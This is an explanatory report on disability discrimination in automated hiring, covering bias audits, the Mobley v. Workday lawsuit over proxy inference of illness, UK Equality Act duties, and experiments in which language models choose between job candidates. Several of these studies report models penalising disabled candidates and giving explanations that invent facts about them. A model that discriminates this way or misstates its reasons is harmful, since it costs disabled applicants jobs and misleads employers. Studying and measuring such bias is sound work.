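CC-305 did not ask about type of disability, so employers would have to ask about it themselves to check subgroups such as screen-reader users. Many people may leave such questions unanswered. In the Department of Labor job programmes reviewed in GAO's *Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act* (2026), 7% of participants reported a disability, and 43% of those did not report what kind.

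The city would first have to find a lawful way to collect the information. A local law cannot authorise an employer to ask a question that the ADA forbids. The EEOC's exception covers invitations that Section 503 requires, and since September 2026 OFCCP has required none. Other EEOC guidance tolerates questions asked for affirmative action, but an audit for bias is not clearly affirmative action, and OFCCP now rejects that guidance too. Asking after an offer is legally easier but would yield no information about the applicants whom the software rejected, and an impact ratio cannot be calculated without them. (European employers face other obstacles, in the rules on sensitive data.)

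The city bars auditors from using inferred race or sex in these audits. Using other information to infer a disability that someone has chosen to conceal would be even more intrusive.

An anonymous survey is more promising. One commenter suggested to OFCCP that contractors collect disability data anonymously or in aggregate after an offer. The agency replied that the employer would still be asking, that people in small groups might be identifiable, and that duplicate or inaccurate answers would limit the data's usefulness. The first objection might not apply if the city or a university ran the survey, because the ADA's ban covers inquiries by employers and similar bodies. Every applicant could receive a link after the hiring decision and report the outcome and any disability. If half of each group in the example replied, regardless of whether they had been hired, the survey would find about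 11 hires among 100 disabled applicants and 80 among 400 others, which gives the correct ratio of 0.55. But the assumption about who replies may be wrong, because rejected applicants may ignore the survey, or answer it more often if they suspect discrimination.

Local Law 144 also permits test data when an employer has too few real records. An auditor could pay disabled volunteers to take an online assessment using their own equipment, then check how well their scores match what they know. No applicant would have to disclose a disability to the employer. But this method would detect only the barriers the auditor had thought to test for, and would not show how many disabled applicants the employer had turned away.

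## Mobley v. Workday: inferring disability nobody disclosed

Plaintiffs can obtain evidence that an outside auditor cannot, because a court can order a company to hand over its records. In *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in San Francisco, job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminates by race, sex, age and disability. Because these claims concern the same software, we can directly compare what it takes to prove each one.

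Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job whose requirements allegedly matched the contract work he was already doing there.

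Workday says the claims are false. It told HR Dive that its customers keep full control of hiring and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability".

### What 100 rejections can show

The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him rewrite it. In July, Judge Rita Lin's order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024) allowed his disparate impact claims to proceed for race, age and disability. Disparate impact is roughly the American equivalent of indirect discrimination, so Mobley does not have to prove that anyone meant to exclude him. Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. She also held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, because they allegedly let its software do part of their hiring.

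At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they make the claim plausible. Lin thought allegations of 100 rejections across many industries, some in the middle of the night, met that standard.

Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports testimony, cited by the plaintiffs, that employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had a 7.6% chance of an offer and the results were independent, the chance of 100 straight rejections would be about 1 in 2,700. But the jobs he wanted may have been more competitive than average. If each application had a 2% chance, the probability of 100 straight rejections would be 13%.

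Even if the rejections are unlikely to be due to chance, they cannot show which of Mobley's characteristics mattered, because he was black, over 40 and disabled in every application. To separate their effects, the plaintiffs need either data on many other applicants or an explanation of how the software could detect each characteristic.

Software could infer Mobley's race and age from his CV, which names Morehouse College, a historically black college for men, and gives 1995 as his year of graduation. The CV does not mention anxiety or depression. For disability, Mobley alleges that many employers required assessments or personality tests on which people with these conditions tend to do worse, and that Workday's software used the results.

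### Jill Hughes's claim

Jill Hughes has asthma and has survived cancer. Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* records that she first joined the lawsuit over age discrimination. She later added a disability claim. Personality tests could not plausibly reveal her conditions, so her disability claim needed a different explanation from Mobley's.

On 6 March 2026, Lin dismissed Hughes's disability claim because the complaint contained "no factual allegations" about how Workday's products discriminated against people with physical disabilities, HR Dive (2026) reported. Lin gave Hughes until 27 March to amend the complaint. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Heather Bussing agreed with the dismissal. She thought software could make good guesses about an applicant's race or age from an application, but doubted that it could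 detect cancer or asthma.

The amended complaint added a mechanism, alleging that hiring software can pick up "proxy indicators" of poor health, such as gaps in employment, medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. On 22 June, Lin allowed this version of the claim to proceed.

This second ruling decided whether Hughes could make the amendment, not whether such inference happens. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday argued the court had not given Hughes permission to add a new theory about proxies. Lin found that the additions fell within the permission she had given. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, Workday did not dispute that the allegations were detailed enough, so Lin did not have to decide even that. Reports that she refused to dismiss the proxy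 claim, such as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), are accurate, but readers could easily mistake the refusal for a finding about the software.

### How a model can learn to mark down illness

The alleged mechanism does not require a model to diagnose anyone. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 old applications, 1,000 of them from disabled people. Its recruiters had met the applicants and, out of prejudice, approved 10% of the disabled applicants and 20% of the others. The recruiters did not care about gaps in employment. However, 400 of the disabled applicants (40%) had a gap, compared with 720 of the others (8%).

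If the data include a column for disability, the model can reproduce the recruiters' decisions by marking down disabled people and giving gaps no weight. If the company deletes that column, a gap helps predict the decision, because the recruiters approved 184 of the 1,120 people with a gap (16.4%) and 1,716 of the 8,880 without one (19.3%). The model therefore learns to mark people down for gaps, although no recruiter did so.

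A gap alone is a weak proxy for disability and leads to a mark-down of only about three percentage points. A combination of details can be a much stronger proxy. Suppose 300 of the disabled applicants had a gap followed by part-time work, as someone recovering from cancer treatment might, and only 30 of the other applicants did. The recruiters approved 36 of these 330 people, or 10.9%. A model that learns this pattern will treat the 300 almost exactly as the prejudiced recruiters did, without any record of who was ill.

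The other 700 disabled applicants are largely unaffected, because nothing in their records sets them apart. If the model selected people at the rates it predicts, it would choose 16.8% of all disabled applicants and 19.2% of applicants without disabilities. The impact ratio would be 0.87, above the usual warning level of 0.8, even though the chances of the 300 disabled applicants whose records do set them apart had fallen by almost half.

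Bussing's doubt is therefore stronger for asthma than for cancer. Months of cancer treatment may leave a gap in a CV, but mild asthma may leave no trace, and a model cannot penalise a condition that has no effect on its data. Workday's denial also does not fully answer the allegation, because software can avoid using or identifying disability, as Workday says its tools do, and still score applicants lower for the consequences of a disability.

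Whether Workday's tools do this depends on what information they use. Its Candidate Skills Match tool compares the skills in a CV with those in a job advertisement and grades the match from "strong" to "low". If that is all it does, an employment gap may have no direct effect, though someone who spent a year in treatment may have fewer recent skills to list. The plaintiffs allege that another tool learns which candidates an employer dislikes and recommends fewer people like them. That would be closer to the example above, but Workday says this tool only connects employers to other companies' products.

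### Why age is easier to prove

On 16 May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally on behalf of a nationwide group, which more than 15,000 people have since joined. She reasoned that the question of whether the system disadvantages people over 40 has the same answer for all of them (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025).

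Part of this advantage is procedural. The federal law on age discrimination borrows its enforcement rules from a wage law, so people in similar situations can join a case together. The standard for notifying them is low, and Lin did not require statistics showing that older applicants did worse. The race and disability claims require an ordinary class action, which is harder to obtain. The plaintiffs requested one on 14 September 2026.

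The evidence differs too. The table combines the law firm Maynard Nexsen's summary of the proxies alleged in the case with details from Mobley's application and the court's rulings.

| Characteristic | What might reveal it to the software | What a claimant has to establish | Stage of the group claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Schools and other affiliations | Their race | Class proposed |
| Age | Year of graduation, years of experience | A date of birth | Collective provisionally certified |
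| Disability | Gaps in employment, medical leave, test results | A condition that meets the ADA's definition, or a record of one | Class proposed |

A birth certificate shows whether someone was over 40 when they applied. A disabled claimant may need medical records, and has to reveal in a lawsuit a disability they may have hidden from employers for fear of discrimination. Disabled applicants also have less in common with one another. Proof that a personality test disadvantages people with depression would help Mobley but not Hughes, while proof about gaps in employment might help Hughes but not Mobley. A court could therefore find that disabled applicants do not share a common question.

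Age is not simple to analyse either. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and reject the proposed classes. It pointed out that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, because the data Workday handed over do not include it. But an analyst could estimate age from graduation dates, and the 15,000 people who joined the group could supply their dates of birth. Nothing on an ordinary CV indicates disability nearly as well as graduation dates indicate age.

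Workday also argues that the plaintiffs' own statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not. This is a serious objection, since a harmful feature should cause more rejections where employers use it. However, the outcomes of people whom almost every employer rejects cannot show much difference between two sets of employers. A better test would compare the success rates of all applicants at the two sets.

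The plaintiffs could also test the proxy claim without knowing who is disabled. They could run pairs of CVs through the software that differ only in whether they contain a gap, and measure how much the gap reduces an applicant's chance of passing. If disabled and other applicants are otherwise alike, then

difference in pass rates = (g₁ − g₂) × p,

where g₁ is the share of disabled applicants with a gap, g₂ the share of other applicants with one, and p the reduction in the chance of passing. Suppose the tests show that a gap lowers the chance from 20% to 5%, so p is 15 percentage points. With the shares from the earlier example, the difference is (0.40 − 0.08) × 15, or 4.8 percentage points. Disabled applicants would pass 14% of the time and others 18.8%, an impact ratio of 0.74.

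The two shares could come from an anonymous survey like the one suggested for New York's audits, with the same uncertainty about who replies.

Lin is due to hear arguments on both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

### The bar on screening out disabled people

An ADA rule may suit Hughes better than a comparison of groups. It bars employers from using tests or other selection criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out an individual with a disability", or a class of such individuals, unless the criteria are necessary for the job and no reasonable accommodation would solve the problem.

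Because the rule mentions "an individual", a claimant can argue that a criterion excluded her because of her disability, even if other disabled people did well. She would not need 149 similar applicants, unlike the auditor in Trewin's hiring example. Hughes would still have to show that the software counted a gap or a period of leave against her, that her illness caused the gap or leave, and that this led to her rejection. Workday's records of her scores could help show the first point. Rerunning her applications without the gap would show how much difference the gap made.

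Few employers could easily defend a general penalty for employment gaps. A hospital might have reason to worry about a surgeon who had not operated for three years, but a year away hardly affects whether someone can answer customers' questions. The hospital could also offer the surgeon refresher training. Accommodation is less useful when the criterion is hidden, because an applicant cannot ask an employer to disregard a gap if she does not know that software is penalising it.

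Lin's 2024 order applied the same three-part test to race, age and disability rather than relying on this individual route. The test requires a significant effect on a group, a specific practice and a causal link between them. The proposed disability class would face the grouping problems described above. An individual claim would avoid some of them but might help only one person.

### The federal government's position

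On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact when enforcing civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The ADA is a civil rights law, so the order appears to discourage federal disability cases that rest on differences between groups. It is less clear whether the order covers a case about one person whom a criterion screened out, because such a case need not compare groups.

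Only Congress can repeal the ADA's rule, and the order does not stop private lawsuits. Lin certified the age group three weeks after Trump signed the order and allowed Hughes's amended claim 14 months after the signing. The administration still treats other parts of the ADA as binding, and it relied on the law's ban on asking applicants about disability when it ended form CC-305 in August 2026.

As a result, applicants can expect less help from federal agencies. When Workday first tried to have Mobley's amended complaint dismissed, the EEOC supported Mobley and cited its own guidance on hiring software, which it later deleted. Even before the order, though, the EEOC had brought no case of its own over employers' use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Its help still matters because it can demand an employer's records while it investigates a complaint, whereas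 a rejected applicant who suspects that software penalised her for medical leave usually has to file a lawsuit, and survive attempts to dismiss it, before she can see any.

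## Language models choosing between job candidates

A language model is an AI system that learns from text to read and write language. Researchers can ask it for judgements, such as which of two people to interview, so they can test directly how it responds to a disability. They can invent a candidate, add a disability to the CV and ask again, thousands of times if necessary. This avoids the problem of small numbers in Trewin's hiring example, because researchers can compare each disabled candidate with a non-disabled one whose CV is otherwise identical.

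Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) used this method to measure the effects of gender, race and disability in a single experiment. On average, the models they tested favoured women and black candidates but penalised disabled ones.

### Building the candidates

The experiment covers 177 occupations, which account for nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, the researchers generated 100 candidates from public data on the education, experience and skills that the work requires. They drew these attributes at random, so a candidate might have a good degree but little experience. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then wrote descriptions of each candidate's past jobs, without names, pronouns or other demographic clues.

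The researchers made eight copies of each CV, one for every combination of male or female, black or white, and disabled or not. The copies differed only in a short block near the top, which gave the candidate's gender, race and disability status along with a declaration of the right to work. For each occupation, the researchers drew 400 pairs of CVs, each from two different original candidates, and asked each model to choose one by answering "1" or "2". Each model therefore made 70,800 choices.

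They tested 29 models, all released in 2025 or earlier. Nine had only been pre-trained, meaning they had learned to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The other 20, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also been post-trained to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Employers almost always use post-trained models.

### The discrimination ratio

The two candidates in a pair differed in qualifications as well as demographics, so the researchers needed a way to separate the effects. For candidates A and B, their equation amounts to

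ln(P(A) / P(B)) = β × D + Q.

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the model picks candidates A and B. D is 1 if only A is disabled, −1 if only B is, and 0 otherwise. Q covers differences in gender, race and qualifications, plus a negligible effect of which CV came first. If only A is disabled and the candidates are otherwise identical, Q is practically zero and P(A) / P(B) equals e^β. This is the discrimination ratio, and a value of 1 means that the model is equally likely to pick either candidate.

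For disability, the post-trained models' β was −0.0663, which gives a ratio of 0.936. The models therefore chose disabled candidates 6.4% less often than otherwise identical candidates without a disability. When a model must choose between two such candidates, the disabled candidate has a 48.3% chance of being chosen (0.936 / 1.936) and the other has a 51.7% chance.

| Candidate | Ratio, pre-trained models | Ratio, post-trained models | Wins per 1,000 contests, post-trained models |
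|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, against a man | 1.03 | 1.13 | 530 |
| Black, against white | 1.02 | 1.08 | 520 |
| Disabled, against non-disabled | 0.97 | 0.94 | 483 |

In the post-trained models, being disabled lowered a candidate's chances about as much as having half a year less education, and being a woman raised them about as much as having an extra year. The size of the disability penalty depends on the statistical method. Two alternative methods the researchers tried gave estimates of about 5% and 9.5%.

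The penalty for disability barely changed with gender or race. As a result, a disabled black woman would still beat an equally qualified white man without a disability, with a ratio of about 1.14, but would lose to a black woman without a disability, with a ratio of about 0.93. An auditor who compared her only with the white man would conclude that her disability did no harm.

These are averages across models, and even the direction of the disability effect varied between them. An employer normally uses one model, so the average is a poor guide to how its own applicants will fare. The largest disability effect came from Olmo-3-7B, a small model from the research institute Ai2, but the contrast between disability and the other two attributes remained when the researchers excluded that model.

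Results for gender and race also vary between studies. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions. Every model's average estimate was higher for men, by about 1% to 3%. Part of the gap came from adjectives, such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. Models may therefore favour women for interviews and still suggest paying them less. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), which tested 14 models with names as the only clue, found that models favouring white-sounding names also tended to favour male names. Racial and gender bias may share a cause in these models, but the study did not test whether disability bias follows the same pattern.

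### What post-training changed

For ten of the post-trained models, Wang, Shen and Thaler also tested the pre-trained version. Post-training increased the disability penalty from 3.4% to 8.3%. It also increased the advantage for women from 2.6% to 13.5% and for black candidates from 1.9% to 10.1%. Measured by β, the effects grew by 152% for disability, 396% for gender and 413% for race.

The percentages make post-training look worse for disabled candidates than it was. Pre-trained models choose almost at random, and the researchers' equation explains almost none of their decisions. Post-training made the models respond more strongly to nearly everything in a CV. The effect of a year's work experience rose by 326%, and the effects of the other qualifications by between 235% and 352%. The disability penalty grew by less than any of these. Before post-training, being disabled reduced a candidate's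 chances by the same amount as having 4.4 months less work experience. Afterwards, the equivalent was 2.6 months. Measured the same way, women's advantage rose slightly, from 3.3 months to 3.8.

Post-training seems to have made the models more decisive in general, without giving disability more weight relative to qualifications. Even so, disabled applicants lose more interviews to a decisive model with a small bias against them than to one that picks almost at random.

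*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared pre-trained and post-trained versions of ten models, using names to signal race and gender and graduation dates to signal age. Post-training raised callback rates for black and female applicants by only 1.5 and 1.1 percentage points, and the change for race almost disappeared when two unusual models were excluded. The clearest change was a 3.6-point fall for older applicants, which appeared in eight of the ten models. The study did not test disability, but its result suggests that disabled people are not the only group for whom post-training makes things worse.

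### Comparison with human employers

Wang, Shen and Thaler take their main human benchmark from Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert (2023), who combined 169 experiments that tested employers with invented applicants. The employers' discrimination ratio was 1.04 for women, 0.68 for black applicants and 0.59 for disabled applicants. Employers responded positively to disabled applicants 41% less often than to non-disabled applicants, while the gap for the models was 6%. Even the 26% gap in Ameri and colleagues' experiment with accounting jobs is four times the models' figure.

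The human employers penalised both black and disabled applicants. The models favoured black applicants but still penalised disabled ones, though less than the employers did. This is the study's strongest evidence that models treat disability differently from race.

Effect sizes are less reliable to compare. Human employers could reply to both applicants or to neither, while the models had to choose one. The employers also believed the applicants were real, and in Ameri and colleagues' experiment they read about a particular condition in a cover letter. The models were given only a brief statement of gender, race and disability, which may have made their choices more cautious. Keita and colleagues cite research in which models that passed explicit tests of bias still relied on stereotypes when comparing two candidates.

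There is little evidence from real workplaces. *Mapping the use of large language models in hiring decisions* (Tripathi, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 10% to 15% of the studies it reviewed used fieldwork or mixed methods.

A small penalty could also do more damage if every employer's model shared it. A candidate rejected by one human recruiter can try another firm, where the recruiter may have different prejudices. Bone and colleagues found that post-training made models agree more, and raised from 5.6% to 17.3% the share of candidates whom at least nine of the ten models tended to reject. Most of this increase probably came from agreement about qualifications. The models in Wang, Shen and Thaler's study disagreed about disability, which offers disabled candidates some protection as long as employers use different models.

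### Possible causes

Wang, Shen and Thaler begin their explanation with the data used to post-train Olmo 3, which Ai2 publishes. The developers of GPT-5 and Gemini don't publish theirs. The Olmo 3 data contains about 2.15 million examples, including 110,295 about safety. The researchers had another language model sort the safety examples by whether they mentioned gender, race or disability, whether they discussed how people in that group should be treated, and whether they argued for the group's equal standing. Human checks agreed with the sorting at least 98% of the time overall. Disability was underrepresented in the data compared with gender and race.

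The researchers also examined the models' internal numbers. They gave a model two candidates, both white men without disabilities, then changed one candidate's label to "disabled" and recorded how these numbers shifted towards choosing one or the other. They repeated this for 1,770 pairs, and did the same for gender and race. Post-training had shifted the response to disability more negatively than the response to gender or race.

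Finally, they suggest that post-training teaches models a norm of equal treatment, which suits gender and race better than disability. A model can treat black and white candidates fairly by ignoring race, but fairness to a disabled candidate may require an accommodation, which means treating that person differently. A norm of ignoring differences gives the model no guidance on how to do this.

The shortage of disability examples and the internal shift were both measured, but the causal explanation connecting them is a conjecture. The data come from one family of models, and its shortage of disability examples cannot explain why other models differ in direction. The internal measurement also nearly restates the result, because it tracks the numbers from which the model produces its answer. It helps locate the penalty inside the model but does not explain how the penalty arose. The experiment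 did not vary the equal-treatment norm. A direct test would post-train two copies of Olmo 3, one with many more examples about disability, and compare their choices.

Some of the other results narrow down the possibilities. When a CV showed no work experience, and therefore no descriptions of skills, the disability penalty grew from 6.9% to 11.4%. Economists call this pattern statistical discrimination, in which a decision-maker who lacks information about a person relies on assumptions about the group. It could hurt disabled people twice, since illness or earlier discrimination may be why they have no experience. Strong general skills helped disabled candidates at least as much as they helped women and black candidates, which fits less well with the idea that disability always fares worst.

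The penalty was also larger in occupations that employ more disabled people, at about 9% where their share was highest and 4% where it was lowest. If the penalty arose simply because models only weakly associate disabled people with particular jobs, it should be smaller in occupations that employ more of them.

### One label for every disability

The candidate profiles in this experiment reported either a disability or none, and did not say whether the person was blind, had depression or used a wheelchair. The 6% figure therefore measures how models respond to the general statement that someone has a disability, and is not an average over disabled people. Models may respond quite differently to a named condition.

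The two CVs in each set of twins were also identical in every other respect, which makes the comparison precise but removes most of the ways disability affects real applications. No candidate took longer over a test because of a screen reader, and any employment gap caused by cancer treatment would also appear on the non-disabled twin's CV. A model that ignored the label would have a perfect ratio of 1, but could still reject Jill Hughes for the employment gaps she thinks Workday's software penalised.

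Every candidate also stated whether they were disabled, which real CVs seldom do. The experiment is a good test of what a model does when it sees such a statement, but it cannot show how often models see one.

### Results by type of disability

An earlier experiment suggests that a single label for disability can miss a lot. For *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) started with the real CV of one of the researchers, a disabled graduate student in computer science. The CV was about ten pages long (University of Washington, 2024). They made versions that each added four items: a leadership award, a scholarship, a place on a panel and membership of a student organisation. In each version, all four items referred either to disability in general or to one of five conditions.

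The researchers asked GPT-4, then a leading model, to rank each enhanced CV against the original for a real research job at a software company. They repeated each comparison ten times. The enhanced CV contained everything in the original plus two honours, so it should have ranked first every time, but it did so in only 15 of 60 comparisons.

They then built a second version of the tool with written instructions to value disability justice, promote inclusive hiring and avoid assumptions about people's abilities. This required no retraining or programming.

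| What the extra items mentioned | Wins out of 10, standard GPT-4 | Wins out of 10, instructed GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Disability in general | 5 | 10 |
| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |

The general disability label was one of the two that standard GPT-4 penalised least. CVs with that label won half their contests, while CVs naming one of five specific conditions won 10 out of 50, or 20%. A study that used only the general label would have missed the worst results. With so few trials, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive. The trials also used one CV and one job, and GPT-4 ranked two identical CVs differently in three trials out of ten.

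GPT-4's explanations often treated the disability-related items as diversity work and as evidence that the candidate was less focused on research. One described the student with cerebral palsy as having a narrow research focus on AI for that condition, a focus that did not appear in the CV. The model did not penalise extra awards unrelated to disability, so the length of the CV was not the problem.

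The instructions raised the total to 37 wins out of 60. They greatly improved the result for deafness but did not improve it for depression, and only the gains for deafness and for disability in general were statistically significant. An employer that tested its instructions only on disability in general would have seen ten wins out of ten and might have considered the problem solved. Instructions may also be fragile. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple anti-bias instructions stopped working once the researchers added realistic detail about the employer's circumstances, though that study concerned race and gender bias.

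Newer models also respond differently to different conditions. In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) had six models write 2,820 conversations between hiring managers about candidates for teaching and software jobs. When the candidate was blind, the managers focused on whether assistive technology would compensate for the blindness. When the candidate was autistic, they tended to predict exceptional concentration. The study measured stereotypes in the conversations, not hiring decisions, so it can't show which condition reduces a candidate's chance of an interview more. An inaccurate stereotype about concentration might help an autistic candidate who applies for a programming job but hurt one who applies to manage people.

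*Schizophrenia more employable than depression?* (Lange, Koliousis and colleagues, 2025) examined GloVe, an older system that represents words as points in space according to how people use them. GloVe placed common mental illnesses such as depression further from "employable" than it placed severe ones. It does not choose candidates, but the finding is another reason not to assume that models penalise conditions in proportion to how much they affect someone's work.

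### Candidates who decline to answer

Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, tested how language models treat the three answers that real applicants can give on a form like CC-305. They gave five small models three candidates with the same name, race, gender and qualifications. One candidate answered "yes" to the question about disability, one answered "no", and one did not want to answer. They chose 16 occupations in which employment rates for disabled and non-disabled people differ by less than two percentage points, so those rates gave little statistical reason to prefer one candidate over another.

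All five models most often chose the candidate who answered "no" when asked about having a disability. Llama 3.2 and Mistral ranked the candidate who declined to answer above the one who said "yes", but GPT-4o-mini did the reverse. An applicant who does not know which model an employer uses therefore cannot tell whether declining or answering "yes" is safer. A person without a disability who declines on principle would be penalized in the same way.

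The design probably exaggerates the effect, because the disability answer was the only difference between the candidates and the models had to pick someone. In Wang, Shen and Thaler's experiment, a difference in experience or education could outweigh the label. But Mistral, for example, explained its choice by praising a candidate who had "built a career without needing accommodations". A model's explanation may not reflect how it made its choice, but an employer who rejected an applicant for needing accommodations would be in legal trouble, since the law often requires them.

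An employer can prevent this kind of discrimination by withholding the answers on form CC-305 from the model, just as the form's rules required withholding them from anyone making a hiring decision. That would also remove the label that Wang, Shen and Thaler tested. It would not have helped the student in Glazko and colleagues' experiment, because her CV revealed her disability. She would have had to delete a scholarship and a leadership award from it to hide her disability from GPT-4.

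## The UK Equality Act: when fairness requires different treatment

British law often requires employers to make allowance for an applicant's disability. If an employer withholds the disability from a language model, the model cannot penalise the applicant for it, but it also cannot make that allowance. Binns and Kirkham argue from UK law that fairness for disabled people needs an approach "fundamentally different" from the one used for other protected characteristics.

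For those other characteristics, the law mostly demands equal treatment. The ban on direct discrimination protects men as well as women, and white people as well as black people. A good motive is no defence, and an organisation cannot justify direct discrimination except in some cases about age. It can justify indirect discrimination, where a rule for everyone puts one group at a disadvantage, but if it has no good justification, it normally has to change the rule for everyone. For disability, the Equality Act adds three rules that depart from this pattern.

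### More favourable treatment

A non-disabled person cannot claim direct discrimination merely because an organisation treated disabled people better. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, explained in 2004 that disability law "necessarily entails an element of more favourable treatment".

This gives the designers of a model more freedom. Some fairness methods use a protected attribute only during development, to find and correct unequal results, and the finished model never receives it. Other methods also give the attribute to the finished model, which can then apply different weights or thresholds to different groups. This second approach often loses less accuracy and preserves the ranking within each group, but many researchers avoid it because they fear it would be direct discrimination. Binns and Kirkham point out that this fear is misplaced where the model uses disability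 to treat disabled people more favourably.

### Reasonable adjustments

Under the *Equality Act 2010*, an organisation must take reasonable steps to avoid putting a disabled person at a substantial disadvantage, compared with people who are not disabled, through a "provision, criterion or practice". "Substantial" only means more than minor or trivial.

The disabled person has to show that they are at a disadvantage, and the organisation is responsible for finding the remedy. Courts judge objectively whether a step is reasonable, and have required some expensive steps. A step can be reasonable even if there is "just a prospect" that it will work, so an employer could not refuse an alternative assessment simply because it doubted the alternative would help.

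An organisation has the same duty when it uses software to make a decision. A hiring system therefore needs to let a recruiter intervene in individual cases, for example by ignoring the time an applicant took, accepting answers in another format or replacing the model's score with a person's assessment.

### Discrimination arising from disability

An organisation also discriminates if it treats a disabled person unfavourably because of "something arising in consequence of" the disability, unless it can show that the treatment was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Claimants do not have to compare themselves with anyone else, and the "something" need only have had more than a trivial influence on the decision. A wheelchair user dismissed for racist remarks won an appeal after arguing that he had been angry about his employer's failure to make adjustments.

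The organisation must have known about the disability, or had enough information that it should have known, but it need not have known that the "something" resulted from the disability. If a British employer knew that an applicant had had cancer, it might have to justify marking her down for an employment gap even if it had never connected the gap to the cancer. She would not have to show that other people who had had cancer also did badly, which is an advantage over the group claims in the Workday case.

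Designers can apply this rule by checking which of a model's inputs a disability could affect. Binns and Kirkham give the example of lending models in which correct capitalisation in a loan application predicts repayment. Someone with dyslexia may capitalise badly and still repay reliably. A lender who knew about the dyslexia would have to justify the lower score, and a correlation among borrowers in general would be weak evidence, because it may not hold for people with dyslexia.

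### Duties in advance and duties to a known person

The duty to make adjustments depends on the organisation's relationship with the disabled person. Under the *Equality Act 2010*, service providers owe it to "disabled persons generally", so they must plan for disabled customers they have never met. A bank that offers loans online should test its application form with screen readers and dictation software before launch, and should give customers another way to apply if the form does not work for them.

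An employer owes the duty to make reasonable adjustments to "an interested disabled person", which in recruitment means someone who has applied for the job or said they may apply. The employer is liable only if it knew about the disability or should have known. A hiring system should therefore ask every applicant at the start whether they need an adjustment, and send the answer to someone who can arrange it. A bank has to consider the needs of blind customers even if they don't disclose their blindness, but it may have no duty to adjust its recruitment test for a blind applicant who doesn't disclose hers.

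Binns and Kirkham think an employer is still unwise to wait for requests. Indirect discrimination does not depend on what the employer knew, and disabled people's circumstances vary so much that an employer that never checks its software will almost inevitably break the law somewhere. Public authorities have an explicit duty to consider equality in advance. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), the equality regulator, says in *Public sector equality duty and data protection* that this duty does not explicitly require authorities to collect data, but that they must understand how their policies affect people with each protected characteristic.

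### A separate pass mark for screen-reader users

Suppose an employer's online test has a pass mark of 70 out of 100. Some questions contain diagrams that screen readers cannot describe, so screen-reader users score 12 points lower on average than they would on an accessible test. The employer could lower the pass mark to 58 for screen-reader users or give them a different test, such as one with written descriptions of the diagrams.

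Either step would be lawful as far as non-disabled applicants are concerned. An applicant who sees normally and scores 65 cannot claim direct discrimination because a blind applicant passed with 60. (A deaf applicant who scored 65 might have an argument, because the permission to favour disabled people only rules out complaints by people who are not disabled.)

Suppose women score 12 points lower than men because the questions assume knowledge that men are more likely to have. If the employer passed women at 58 and men at 70, every man who scored between 58 and 69 would have a claim for direct discrimination, and the employer's wish to correct a flawed test would be no defence. A lower pass mark for black applicants would be unlawful for the same reason. If the employer gave women or black applicants a different test, an applicant of either sex or any race who got the harder test could bring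 a claim, although a different test is not automatically less favourable to anyone. The employer's safest course is to replace the flawed questions for everybody. UK law allows some "positive action" to help disadvantaged groups, but within narrow limits in employment.

A separate pass mark for screen-reader users may be lawful and still leave some of them at a disadvantage. The four applicants in the table lose an average of 12 points to the diagrams, but the loss varies among them, perhaps because they use different software or know different workarounds.

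| Applicant | Score on an accessible test | Points lost | Actual score | Result at 70 | Result at 58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | 5 | 69 | Fail | Pass |
| B | 74 | 12 | 62 | Fail | Pass |
| C | 74 | 30 | 44 | Fail | Fail |
| D | 60 | 1 | 59 | Fail | Pass |

On an accessible test, A, B and C would pass and D would fail. With the separate pass mark, A, B and D pass and C fails. The pass rate is 75% in both cases. If 75% of other applicants pass too, the test achieves perfect statistical parity, and the 12-point allowance exactly cancels the average loss.

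None of this helps C, who knows as much as A and B and fails only because of the diagrams. The employer owes the duty to C personally, so once it knows about C's disability, it has to take reasonable steps to remove C's disadvantage. The advantage it gave D does not count towards meeting that duty. An accessible test would give the right result for all four.

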